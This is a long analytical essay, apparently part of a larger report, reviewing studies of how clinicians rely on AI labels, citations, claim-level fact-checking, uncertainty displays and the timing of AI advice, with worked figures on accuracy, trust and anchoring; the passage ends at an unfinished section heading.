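Explanations can improve experts' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. But only 34 of them improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20, about a quarter, got worse. A hospital that looked only at the average would not notice such declines among its own dermatologists.

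Evidence of this kind is much scarcer than one might expect. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, closely examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and found that 84 had no evaluation with users. They included 82 user studies in their review, yet conclude that the value of explainable AI methods has to be proven in practice.

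Clinicians' preferences remain useful for designing an explanation, because an explanation can't help if nobody reads it. But they are a poor basis for choosing between explanations, because clinicians will prefer a fluent reason to a few highlighted words, which may include uninformative ones such as "and". The fluent reason could make clinicians more willing to accept every label, including the wrong ones. They would probably report more trust in the model and more satisfaction with it, while their relative self-reliance (RSR) fell.

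Before choosing between highlighted words and written reasons, a hospital could test them by having nurses judge old messages before and after seeing the model's labels, with highlighted words for half of the nurses and written reasons for the rest. The better explanation leads nurses to reject more of the wrong labels without rejecting more of the right ones, even if they like it less. The test should also include a third group of nurses who see only the label, since physicians in the skin study did best with the label alone.

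## Showing sources beside the model's output

Software can also show the text that an output is based on, such as a guideline passage or a sentence from the patient's record. Unlike a reason the model writes, this text comes from someone else, so a clinician can use it to check the output. But clinicians can mistake a source on the right topic for proof. In a 2026 study, physicians answered far more dermatology questions correctly after seeing a model's cited answers. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, however, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

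### Forty-six physicians and an assistant with citations

Chanda and colleagues built the assistant, called CORA, to search 72 European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook. One model checks whether the passages found so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it rewords the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, then receives the ten best passages, picks an answer and lists the passages it used.

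The physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of these physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

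Going by the counts, CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same decisions, so the average physician would have scored higher by copying all of its answers. The physicians' reliance on CORA falls short of appropriate reliance as Schemmer and colleagues define it.

The table shows two measures, each split by whether a citation seemed supportive. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures switching to CORA's right answer, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures keeping a right answer when CORA was wrong.

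| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The bottom row looks balanced because it averages two very different patterns. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer nearly always kept their own answer when it was right, but also kept it most of the time when it was wrong. Physicians who saw support usually switched, whether or not they should have. The RSR figures are based on small numbers, and their 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

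(The 23 cases in the top row are not the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned overall. They abandoned 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, 15 of them with a citation that seemed supportive. In the other six cases CORA agreed with them, and they changed their answer anyway. Perhaps a cited passage made them doubt it, or they clicked the wrong option.)

### Should the physicians have trusted the citations less?

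In this study, physicians would have lost more right answers than they saved by distrusting the citations, even though an RSR of 35% seems like a reason to warn them. The next table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. The last two rows are calculated from the study's counts.

| Right answers | A citation seemed supportive (144 decisions) | No citation seemed supportive (75 decisions) |
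|---|---|---|
| What physicians achieved | 101 | 40 |
| If they had always kept their own answer | 23 | 25 |
| If they had always taken CORA's answer | 121 | 50 |

If physicians had treated the seemingly supported answers as sceptically as the others, they would have ended with about 62 right answers in the middle column instead of 101. Switching was usually a reasonable choice given what they knew.

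It was a sound choice because CORA was right in 84% of those 144 disagreements. But only about 16% of the errors flagged by the best radiology proofreader were real, so a quotation that made its flags more persuasive could easily do more harm than good.

A better remedy would be to help physicians tell a passage that establishes the answer from one that only discusses the same disease. Their ratings of the citations were informative but far from reliable. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the rest. Most raters also saw support for 11 of its 24 wrong answers.

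Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. This is probably a little too strong, because an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the answer key of an existing exam question. Guidelines change and differ between countries, so in some of the 15 cases a physician may have followed sound evidence to an answer the key didn't accept. I expect this was rare, but with only 23 cases, two or three such cases would make a visible difference.

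### Perceived support was not randomized

The study doesn't show that supportive-looking citations caused physicians to abandon right answers, because good and bad citations weren't assigned at random. The physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer and comparing it with their own.

Physicians who were less sure of their own answers may have been more likely both to think the cited passage supported CORA's answer and to switch to it. This difference in confidence could produce the pattern in the table even if the citations had no effect, so the figures show only an association between perceived support and switching.

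The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so the rise in accuracy could have come from the answers alone. Thinking about the question twice might have contributed, but probably not much. In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and judging by the counts, the physician never reached the right answer in any of them, though these may have been the hardest questions.

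Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle more of this question by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. They also cite an earlier experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. So citations plausibly have some causal effect on trust, but more trust doesn't necessarily lead people to switch their answers.

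In some ways the study made physicians more careful than they would be at work. They had to rate every passage before they could revise an answer, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences for them. A busy clinician might see a citation and not read the passage. On the other hand, the study hid the sources' titles. A clinician who can see that a passage comes from an outdated guideline has another reason to reject it.

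### Trust rises easily

Most other studies of sources measured clinicians' opinions of the sources. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows a preview of the guideline text behind each recommendation. They rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT's, and trusted UroBot more in each comparison.

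That preference was reasonable, because 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or didn't exist, according to the study. But the urologists also judged UroBot's recommendations correct more often (73% against 50%), so we can't tell how much of the trust came from the sources rather than from better advice.

Clinicians can also gain confidence from evidence they haven't taken in. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw predictions for invented myeloma patients and information on how the prediction model had been validated. They rated the model as more reliable after viewing the validation information, but most couldn't describe the validation procedures.

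### Checking an answer one claim at a time

When a citation comes at the end of a paragraph, the clinician has to work out which sentence it supports. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, split an answer into single claims and checked each one. For example, "give trastuzumab for a year, with a heart scan every three months" contains one claim about how long to treat and another about how often to scan.

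Their software works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes an answer from guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into claims. The median answer had seven.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the seven most similar guideline passages, and GPT-4o marks the claim true or false.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the false claims and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims.

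The question also counts as a source in the third step. Otherwise, the software would reject a claim about the patient's age because no guideline mentions it.

The team tested the method on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. One medically trained scientist, working under supervision, judged that checking improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. But GPT-4o identified only 46% of the false claims, though it rarely rejected a true one (specificity was 99%). Newer models may find more errors, but a clinician would still need to know how many they miss.

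The links to the guidelines were also sometimes wrong. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o's first choice of passage was correct for 75% of claims, and one of its top three was correct for 91.9%. An interface that showed only the first choice would therefore give clinicians the wrong passage for about a quarter of the claims.

The same group ran a randomized trial with 356 clinicians. It compared more traditional explanations of oncology recommendations with a format that split each recommendation into single claims and linked each claim to its source guideline. Vladika and colleagues report that clinicians trusted the recommendations substantially more when they saw the separate claims. This result doesn't show whether clinicians also made more correct decisions.

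More trust would be welcome if clinicians placed it in claims that are correct. A useful next trial would include recommendations with a false claim that the checker had passed, and count how often clinicians noticed it. CORA's results suggest that a linked guideline could make such a claim harder for them to reject.

### Errors that survive the check

The false claims that get through may also be hard to spot. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a similar checker for answers about heart disease. An expert reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five wrong, though none was invented. One answer gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another repeated the error. A third answer presented a Class IIa recommendation (should be considered) as Class I (recommended).

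The link to the guideline helps only if the reader compares the guideline's number with the model's. A cardiologist who knows the topic could easily miss a difference of five beats, even with the guideline on the screen.

After adjusting for how the claims were sampled, the study estimates that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That is low for one claim, but it adds up over an answer. At that rate, if errors are independent, an answer with seven claims has about a 20% chance of containing at least one wrong claim that passed the check:

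1 − 0.968⁷ ≈ 0.20

A clinician who sees seven approved claims may well assume that the whole answer is safe.

### The patient's own text and the outside literature

CORA's citations and the guideline links point to outside literature. For text labels, the note, report or message that the model labelled is usually a more useful source, because clinicians can sometimes use it to determine whether the label is right. A guideline can be accurate and relevant to the topic without applying to the particular patient.

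| Label (invented examples) | What the patient's text can show | What the literature can show |
|---|---|---|
| "Follow-up CT recommended" | Whether the radiologist recommended a CT | When a nodule of this size usually needs one |
| "Urgent" | Which symptoms the patient described | Which symptoms are often dangerous |
| "High risk of readmission" | Which risk factors the record mentions | How often similar patients return |

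Suppose a patient writes that her arm is numb, and a model labels the message "urgent" and links to a stroke guideline. The guideline correctly warns that sudden numbness can be a sign of a stroke, but the patient may also have written that her arm has been numb for six years and that she wants a new splint. Showing that sentence beside the label would help the nurse more than the guideline would.

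Even experts struggle to connect medical claims to evidence from clinical trials, as *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. The physicians who used CORA had an easier task in one respect, because an exam question contains the facts needed to answer it. A nurse reading a message would often need to ask for more information.

The patient's text also has limits as a source. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in visit notes that AI scribes wrote from recorded conversations. A panel tried to verify each suspected error.

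| Suspected error | Candidates | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 (32.2%) |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 (24.6%) |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 78 (6.1%) |

According to the study, a dose is either right or wrong, while deciding whether a fact is missing takes judgment about what belongs in the note. This explanation is plausible, but the low rate for missing facts could also mean that most of the candidates were false alarms. Either way, a link is a poor tool for finding omissions, because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy has no sentence about it to click.

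The record also lacks some of the information clinicians need. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians who tried a diagnostic assistant did not trust it when a decision depended on physical signs or how the patient felt, because the model had no access to either. They gained confidence from opening the evidence behind its output, but abruptly lost trust when that evidence made no clinical sense. This is roughly how sources should affect trust, provided the bad evidence is as easy to recognize as a risk factor with a value of zero.

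### Clicking from a sentence to the record

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tests a faster way to find the right line in a long record. When a clinician clicks on any sentence in an AI summary of the patient's history, the software opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the closest matching sentence and highlights it.

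The software finds the match the way other software retrieves similar patients, but it compares single sentences. It classifies a summary sentence as "verified" if the best similarity score is at least 0.70.

That term overstates what the score shows, because the score measures only how similar two sentences are. A pair like "takes warfarin" and "no longer takes warfarin" may well score above 0.70, and a clinician who relies on the category without clicking through to the source won't see the contradiction. The team chose the threshold by reviewing examples and didn't formally validate it.

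Each summary sentence links to one sentence in one note. A summary might mention warfarin and link to a March note in which a doctor started it. If another doctor stopped it in June, the link is accurate but the summary is misleading.

Clinicians in the study liked the interface. The 46 participants, who included medical students, tried it on invented patient records and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Several said that one click was much easier than scrolling through a whole note. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how long verification took, how accurate it was or whether anyone caught an unsupported statement. All three authors hold shares in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface, and two of them co-founded it.

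### Who checks, and how much

Participants in the click-to-inspect study looked up important or surprising statements but didn't want to check every sentence. That is a sensible way to read a summary, but it is likely to miss a wrong statement that looks ordinary. If a clinician checks the sources for 8 of 40 sentences and the one wrong sentence doesn't stand out, they have a 20% chance of catching it. Penda's clinicians ran a similar risk when they skipped the first version of AI Consult for cases that looked familiar.

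Clinicians who check everything avoid that problem but lose most of the time saved. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on whether patients were following their treatment. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, and the interface had features to help them verify the contents. But reviewing took as long as before, because they were responsible for the report and still had to check all of it.

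Even a full check misses some errors. Three clinicians in *CARE* (2026) read LLM summaries alongside the source text, with software that flagged possible problems. They removed or rewrote 56% of the summary sentences that the source didn't support and left the rest unchanged. All three were co-authors of the study, so they knew better than most readers what to look for. With only three people, the percentage is imprecise, but the result is a reason not to assume that a clinician with the source on the screen will find the errors.

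Text labels suit this kind of checking better than summaries do, because a label usually makes one claim. For longer outputs, software could direct the clinician to the claims most likely to be wrong. In the cardiology study, a second model flagged some of the claims the checker had accepted. In the expert's sample, 27.3% of the flagged claims were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the unflagged ones. The 27.3% figure apparently comes from just 11 claims, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own notes before letting clinicians skip the unflagged claims.

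## When the output appears and in what form

Duke's nurses see a label before they open a message, and Penda's clinicians see one while they are still writing the note. Software could instead show the label only after the clinician has made a judgement. In a 2026 randomized trial, physicians who diagnosed written cases did about equally well whether they saw the model's output before or after giving their own answer. Committing to an answer first took slightly longer, and the model tended to repeat what the physician had written. The form of the output also affects how clinicians use it, but a form they like doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

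### Anchoring and independence

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. If a message arrives labeled "urgent", a nurse starts from that label and looks for reasons to change it. Without the label, she might have read the same message as routine.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

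A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* averaged 0.51. A pathologist who first estimated 20% tumour cells and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up at about 30%. The AI's estimates influenced the pathologists more under time pressure.

Moving halfway toward the advice can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either one. But the clinician has to form an independent estimate, and one who sees the 40% first may never arrive at 20%.

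Independence also makes errors easier to find. Suppose a nurse and a model each label the same 100 messages as urgent or routine. The nurse gets 20 wrong, the model gets 10 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the nurse judges first, they will disagree on about 26 messages and both be wrong on only 2. If she accepts the model's labels instead, all 10 of its mistakes go through without any disagreement. The benefit would be smaller in practice, since clinicians and models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

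### Seventy physicians and two orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with a custom prompt.

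In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the AI and saw its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, they answered with ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI returned its own analysis and a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

| | AI first | AI second |
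|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Score before seeing the AI's analysis | – | 75% |
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The three-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This advantage may be real, but it is less certain than its confidence interval (1 to 16 points) suggests, because the statistical test apparently treated every case as independent even though most physicians contributed several.

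Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored without AI. That figure comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so some of the group's improvement could come from looking at each case twice. The AI alone averaged 87%, and neither group did better than that. (The abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median.)

The difference in time could also be due to chance. However, six physicians in the AI-second group didn't follow the procedure, for example by leaving out their own answers. The others in that group averaged 723 seconds, about 15% more than the AI-first group. A nurse who only chooses between "urgent" and "routine" would lose much less time. At five extra seconds per message, 100 messages would take about eight minutes longer.

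### Did the physicians anchor on the AI?

Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI is more persuasive when physicians see its advice first, but their trial can't show this. They didn't plant errors in the advice, and the AI scored higher than physicians did alone, so a physician who copied it would usually have done better. The main argument for having physicians commit to their own answer first is that it protects them when the AI is wrong, and they didn't report those cases separately.

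Other evidence on timing is mixed. In the skin-image study, physicians deferred more to the AI when its answer came first. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped physicians who hadn't yet formed a hypothesis and did little for those who had. Late advice did have an effect in Everett and colleagues' trial. In the AI-second group, all 14 physicians who asked the AI nothing beyond the required input still changed their answers.

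Seeing a machine's opinion first doesn't always make clinicians less critical. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms after a first reader. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. The researchers hid the first reader's identity in some cases, so the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

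### The model can anchor too

In the AI-second group, the prompt told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers evidently influenced its analysis. Everett and colleagues found that all three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases when the model had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small, with 29 cases from each group.

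A physician would naturally take such a match as confirmation, although the AI was partly repeating the physician's own list. In the AI-second order, the physician therefore answered independently but the model did not. Software could keep both independent by running the model on the case alone and saving the result before adding the physician's answers.

That is harder with clinical notes, because a note often contains its author's opinion. AI Consult has to read the clinician's diagnosis to check it. Radiology reports and patient messages are easier, since the clinician who will act on them usually hasn't written anything yet.

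The clinician's influence on the model can also help, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) suggests. A model that follows a good clinician's reasoning may give better advice but is less useful as a check on that clinician.

### One recommendation or several options

Most text labels commit to a single answer, which might encourage automation bias. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether looser advice would leave more room for physicians' own reasoning. They gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The AI's advice was often poor in these cases. A decision counted as optimal if it was among the treatments a panel of five experts rated highest.

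| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms differed significantly from no advice, but showing a single recommendation worked significantly better than showing options to avoid. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment, for example by following the advice on fluids but departing from the advice on drugs that raise blood pressure. A single recommendation may have given them something specific to disagree with, while several options took effort to sort out. This explanation is tentative, since only seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder.

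The benefit may not carry over to a yes/no flag, where the only alternative is the opposite answer. It is more plausible for a severity tier, where a nurse who doubts "urgent" can choose "soon".

### Chat, screens and voice

Clinicians often want a definite answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), one participant responded to the label "medium risk" by asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

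In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found the same preference when 12 US clinicians used an LLM chat tool on two complicated hospital cases. Five of them also reviewed 14 mock-up screens that presented the model's recommendations in different ways. Nobody used a voice tool in the study, so the last row of the table comes from interviews.

| | What clinicians used or liked | What they skipped or disliked |
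|---|---|---|
| Chat | Doses, drug names, signs that their plan was acceptable | Most of the model's reasoning and alternatives |
| Screens | Scores, side-by-side cards, decision graphs | Confidence percentages, sliders, details hidden behind a click |
| Voice | Recording a visit and drafting the note | Spoken advice, which they couldn't skim |

In chat, clinicians mostly looked up facts and skimmed the response in about 70% of encounters. One had already decided on an antibiotic plan and asked about the vancomycin dose. The model returned several paragraphs with reasons and alternatives, but the clinician stopped reading at the dose. Clinicians could easily skip a written reason beside a text label in the same way.

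Clinicians read the model's answers more critically when they first had to write a note to an imagined specialist and use it as the prompt than when they could type freely. They checked whether the answer addressed their main concern and whether its steps came in a sensible order. Writing down the problem may help for the same reason as committing to a judgement, but the two groups were made up of different clinicians, and the researchers guided those who wrote notes more closely.

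One clinician didn't know what to do with "63% confidence", yet the most popular screens used scores, such as 99 for the antibiotic linezolid. Clinicians can see at a glance from a score of 99 which drug ranks first, but with 63% they have to decide whether that is enough. Being easier to use doesn't make the score more reliable, and a hospital that showed one would need to check what a 99 meant in practice.

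Voice may work better for collecting information than for giving advice. Although one clinician complained that an AI scribe had attributed her words to the patient, physicians in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations did better with the assistant that listened in.

### Why higher confidence isn't enough

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* shows that confidence can rise without a clear gain in accuracy. The 16 participants, who included physicians, nurses and students, each reviewed ten past patients and estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year or that a multiple pregnancy would end in preterm birth. For five of the patients, they had an AI assistant that used test results and other structured records to plot the patient's risk over time, rank the risk factors and write a summary.

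Average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with the assistant (p = .018). The researchers compared accuracy for only eight participants, and it rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (p = .619). With five patients per person in each condition, that is 29 correct answers out of 40 instead of 25. The assistant may have helped accuracy, but a difference of four answers is far too small to tell.

Confidence is useful when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because clinicians use it to decide when to look again or ask a colleague. Suppose a nurse mislabels 20 of 100 messages and asks a colleague about the 30 she is least sure of, which include 12 of her mistakes. If a model makes her more confident about everything, she might ask about only 15, including 6 of her mistakes. Her own accuracy hasn't changed, but six more mistakes go unchecked. The study doesn't report whether confidence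 rose more for correct answers.

Senior clinicians (more than five years' experience) checked the assistant's output more than juniors did. They inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and more often compared past trends with current results. With the assistant, juniors' accuracy fell from 73% to 60%, while seniors' rose from 56% to 80%. This fits the worry that inexperienced clinicians accept a model's output too readily. But the accuracy figures and the recordings of how people used the assistant each cover only three juniors, and the juniors' drop in accuracy amounts to two answers.

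### Uncertainty for the whole answer or its parts

Showing the model's uncertainty could make clinicians more cautious, as the coloured confidence signal in the ChatGPT trial was meant to do. That signal applied to the whole recommendation. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty scores for a whole answer, each reasoning step and each word.

The participants were 192 US adults without medical jobs, most of them with a university degree, so clinicians might respond differently. Each answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time.

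| Uncertainty shown for | Main differences from no uncertainty display |
|---|---|
| The whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Each reasoning step | Less confidence in their own answers, 43% fewer link clicks and 28% fewer web searches |
| Each word | More agreement with the AI (73% against 67%) |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. People who saw scores for each step seem to have relied on the display instead of checking the sources. Highlighting uncertain words may have made the rest of the answer look safer than it was.

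The word scores came from the probabilities with which the model generated each word, while the other scores came from asking the model how sure it was, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. More accurate scores might also have worked better, since models are often confident when they are wrong.

Breaking advice into parts can be persuasive even without uncertainty scores. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI combined one assessment based on an image with another based on listed attributes. When the two agreed, showing them separately raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%. It also lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the net effect was a gain of about four percentage points:

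0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 ≈ 3.8

If the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes would do more harm than good. The AI was no more accurate when its parts agreed than when they disagreed, so their agreement was not a good reason to trust it more.

### Before, after or only on disagreement

A hospital could show a text label at any of three points. Researchers have so far compared only the first two, and only for diagnostic advice.

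| When the label appears | Main advantage | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clinician reads the text | Staff can sort their work by it | The clinician may anchor on it | Yes for diagnoses, by Everett and colleagues; clinics use it for messages but haven't compared it with later display |
| After the clinician has judged | The clinician's judgement is independent | An extra step for every text | Yes for diagnoses, in the same trial; not for text labels |
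| Only if the clinician and the model disagree | Fewer interruptions | Clinicians must record a judgement and may read silence as approval | Not against the other two |

Whether to show a label before or after the clinician reads the text depends on what the label is for. An urgency label has to come first if it is used to choose which message a nurse opens next. A clinic could still sort the inbox by urgency and hide the word "urgent" until she had read the message, although the message's place at the top would be a hint. A complication grade or a follow-up flag can wait until the clinician has read the text, as long as someone is certain to read it.

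Showing labels only on disagreement looks most attractive where clinicians already record a judgement as part of their ordinary work. If a radiologist recommends a CT and the clinician discharges the patient without ordering one, the software can flag the missing order without requiring an extra click. In the earlier example of a physician who sorted 200 reports, this approach would produce 40 interruptions, and the model would be right in 30 of them. Penda's red alerts are similar in that they respond to what the clinician has written, but the trials compared them only with no alerts, not with alerts shown at a different time.

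Clinicians could also ask for the label only when they are unsure. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) reports encouraging results from a simulation of this approach, though it doesn't weigh them against the extra work of judging every case first. But clinicians who are confident and wrong won't ask, which was also the weakness of AI Consult's first version. An automatic check for disagreement would catch some of those mistakes. It would still miss cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake, as they did on ten reports in the 200-report example.

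## Why clinicians resist or adopt these tools

In surveys, clinicians who trust LLMs and have already tried one are more willing to use them at work. Concern for their reputation can discourage them, because colleagues think less of a physician who uses AI. But fear of lawsuits can be a reason to go along with an AI, since mock jurors are harder on a radiologist who overrules one that turns out to be right. Almost none of this evidence comes from labels on text, so it is more useful for understanding clinicians' motives than for predicting how many would open a particular flag.

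### Who says they would use an LLM

In *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 physicians and 81 nurses at five large Chinese hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. They asked about LLMs in general, as a source of medical information and decision support. Just under half (116 of 240) were willing to adopt them.

| | Willing | Unwilling or unsure | Adjusted odds ratio for willingness (95% confidence interval) |
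|---|---|---|---|
| Had used an LLM before | 48% | 26% | 5.61 (3.02 to 10.44) |
| Trust in LLMs (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 2.78 | 3.78 (2.15 to 6.63) |
| Clarity about legal responsibility (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 2.84 | 1.56 (1.07 to 2.27) |
| Privacy concerns (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.97) |
| Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 2.52 | Not in the main text |

Willing and unwilling clinicians' average ratings differed by 1.18 points on usefulness but only 0.42 on trust, the smallest gap of the four ratings. The paper still calls trust the dominant predictor of willingness, which is possible because adjusting for other factors can reveal an effect that isn't visible in the averages. Without an odds ratio for usefulness, it is hard to say whether trust or usefulness matters more.

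The survey also found that 70% of clinicians in the richest provinces were willing to adopt these tools, compared with 24% in the poorest. This gap is about as large as any in the survey, although Yang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that attitudes mattered more than demographic and structural factors. Clinicians in poorer provinces may have slower software and nobody to call when it fails, which could make their reluctance sensible.

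It is also unclear whether trying an LLM makes clinicians more willing, or whether those who were already willing are more likely to try one. Of the 88 clinicians who had used one, 32 were still unwilling or unsure.

### Accurate alerts matter more than matching explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care, and showed them a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. The tool works from the patient's electronic record, including vital signs, and doesn't label text.

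Each clinician saw alerts for two patients, with two explanations of each alert from different methods. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the other left it out. SHAP and integrated gradients showed the same kind of disagreement on medical papers. The disagreement mostly didn't worry the clinicians. A senior nurse would take the alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong with the patient.

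That makes sense for an alert that sends someone to the bedside, where they can examine the patient instead of relying on the explanation, but less sense for a label such as "high risk of readmission", which the clinician can't check by looking at the patient. Both alerts were correct, so the interviews can't show whether an odd explanation would help anyone catch a false alert.

The 14 clinicians were concerned about false alarms and extra work. One junior doctor said that people use the tools that take the least effort. A senior doctor would trust the software to list the patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose, which is encouraging for labels that only sort an inbox. But none of the clinicians had used AI-driven decision support at work, so they were partly describing a tool they imagined.

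Making models more accurate may also increase trust less than developers hope. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants with different levels of medical expertise rated LLMs' and physicians' analyses of clinical cases. Participants saw LLMs with higher scores on standard medical tests as more capable, but each further gain in score improved their opinion by less.

### How German trainees check the output

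In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly through free apps on their own devices. They used it mainly to get ideas for a diagnosis. Twelve had come across hallucinations, including invented references.

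| Way of checking an answer | Trainees (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Compare it with a guideline or a trusted reference | 12 |
| Judge it by their own medical knowledge | 9 |
| Read the sources the AI gives | 6 |
| Question the AI further | 6 |

The first check is the safest, but it takes time. The second fails where a trainee most needs help because, as one trainee put it, noticing a mistake takes a certain amount of knowledge. Questioning the AI is probably the weakest check, because models readily gave a wrong answer when researchers hinted at it in exam questions.

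Fourteen trainees said the decision remained the physician's, yet three admitted that an AI answer had strongly influenced them. Nine used AI to confirm what they already thought, often because they had no senior colleague to ask. Nine also mentioned a false sense of security. The AI's agreement means little if the trainee's question already contained the suspected diagnosis.

The researchers contacted 48 trainees, and the 17 who took part may well be keener on AI than the rest. These participants also chose which tool to use, what to ask it and when. A hospital's label appears whether or not the clinician wants help, so a doctor who often uses ChatGPT won't necessarily welcome one.

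### Why willingness is weak evidence of use

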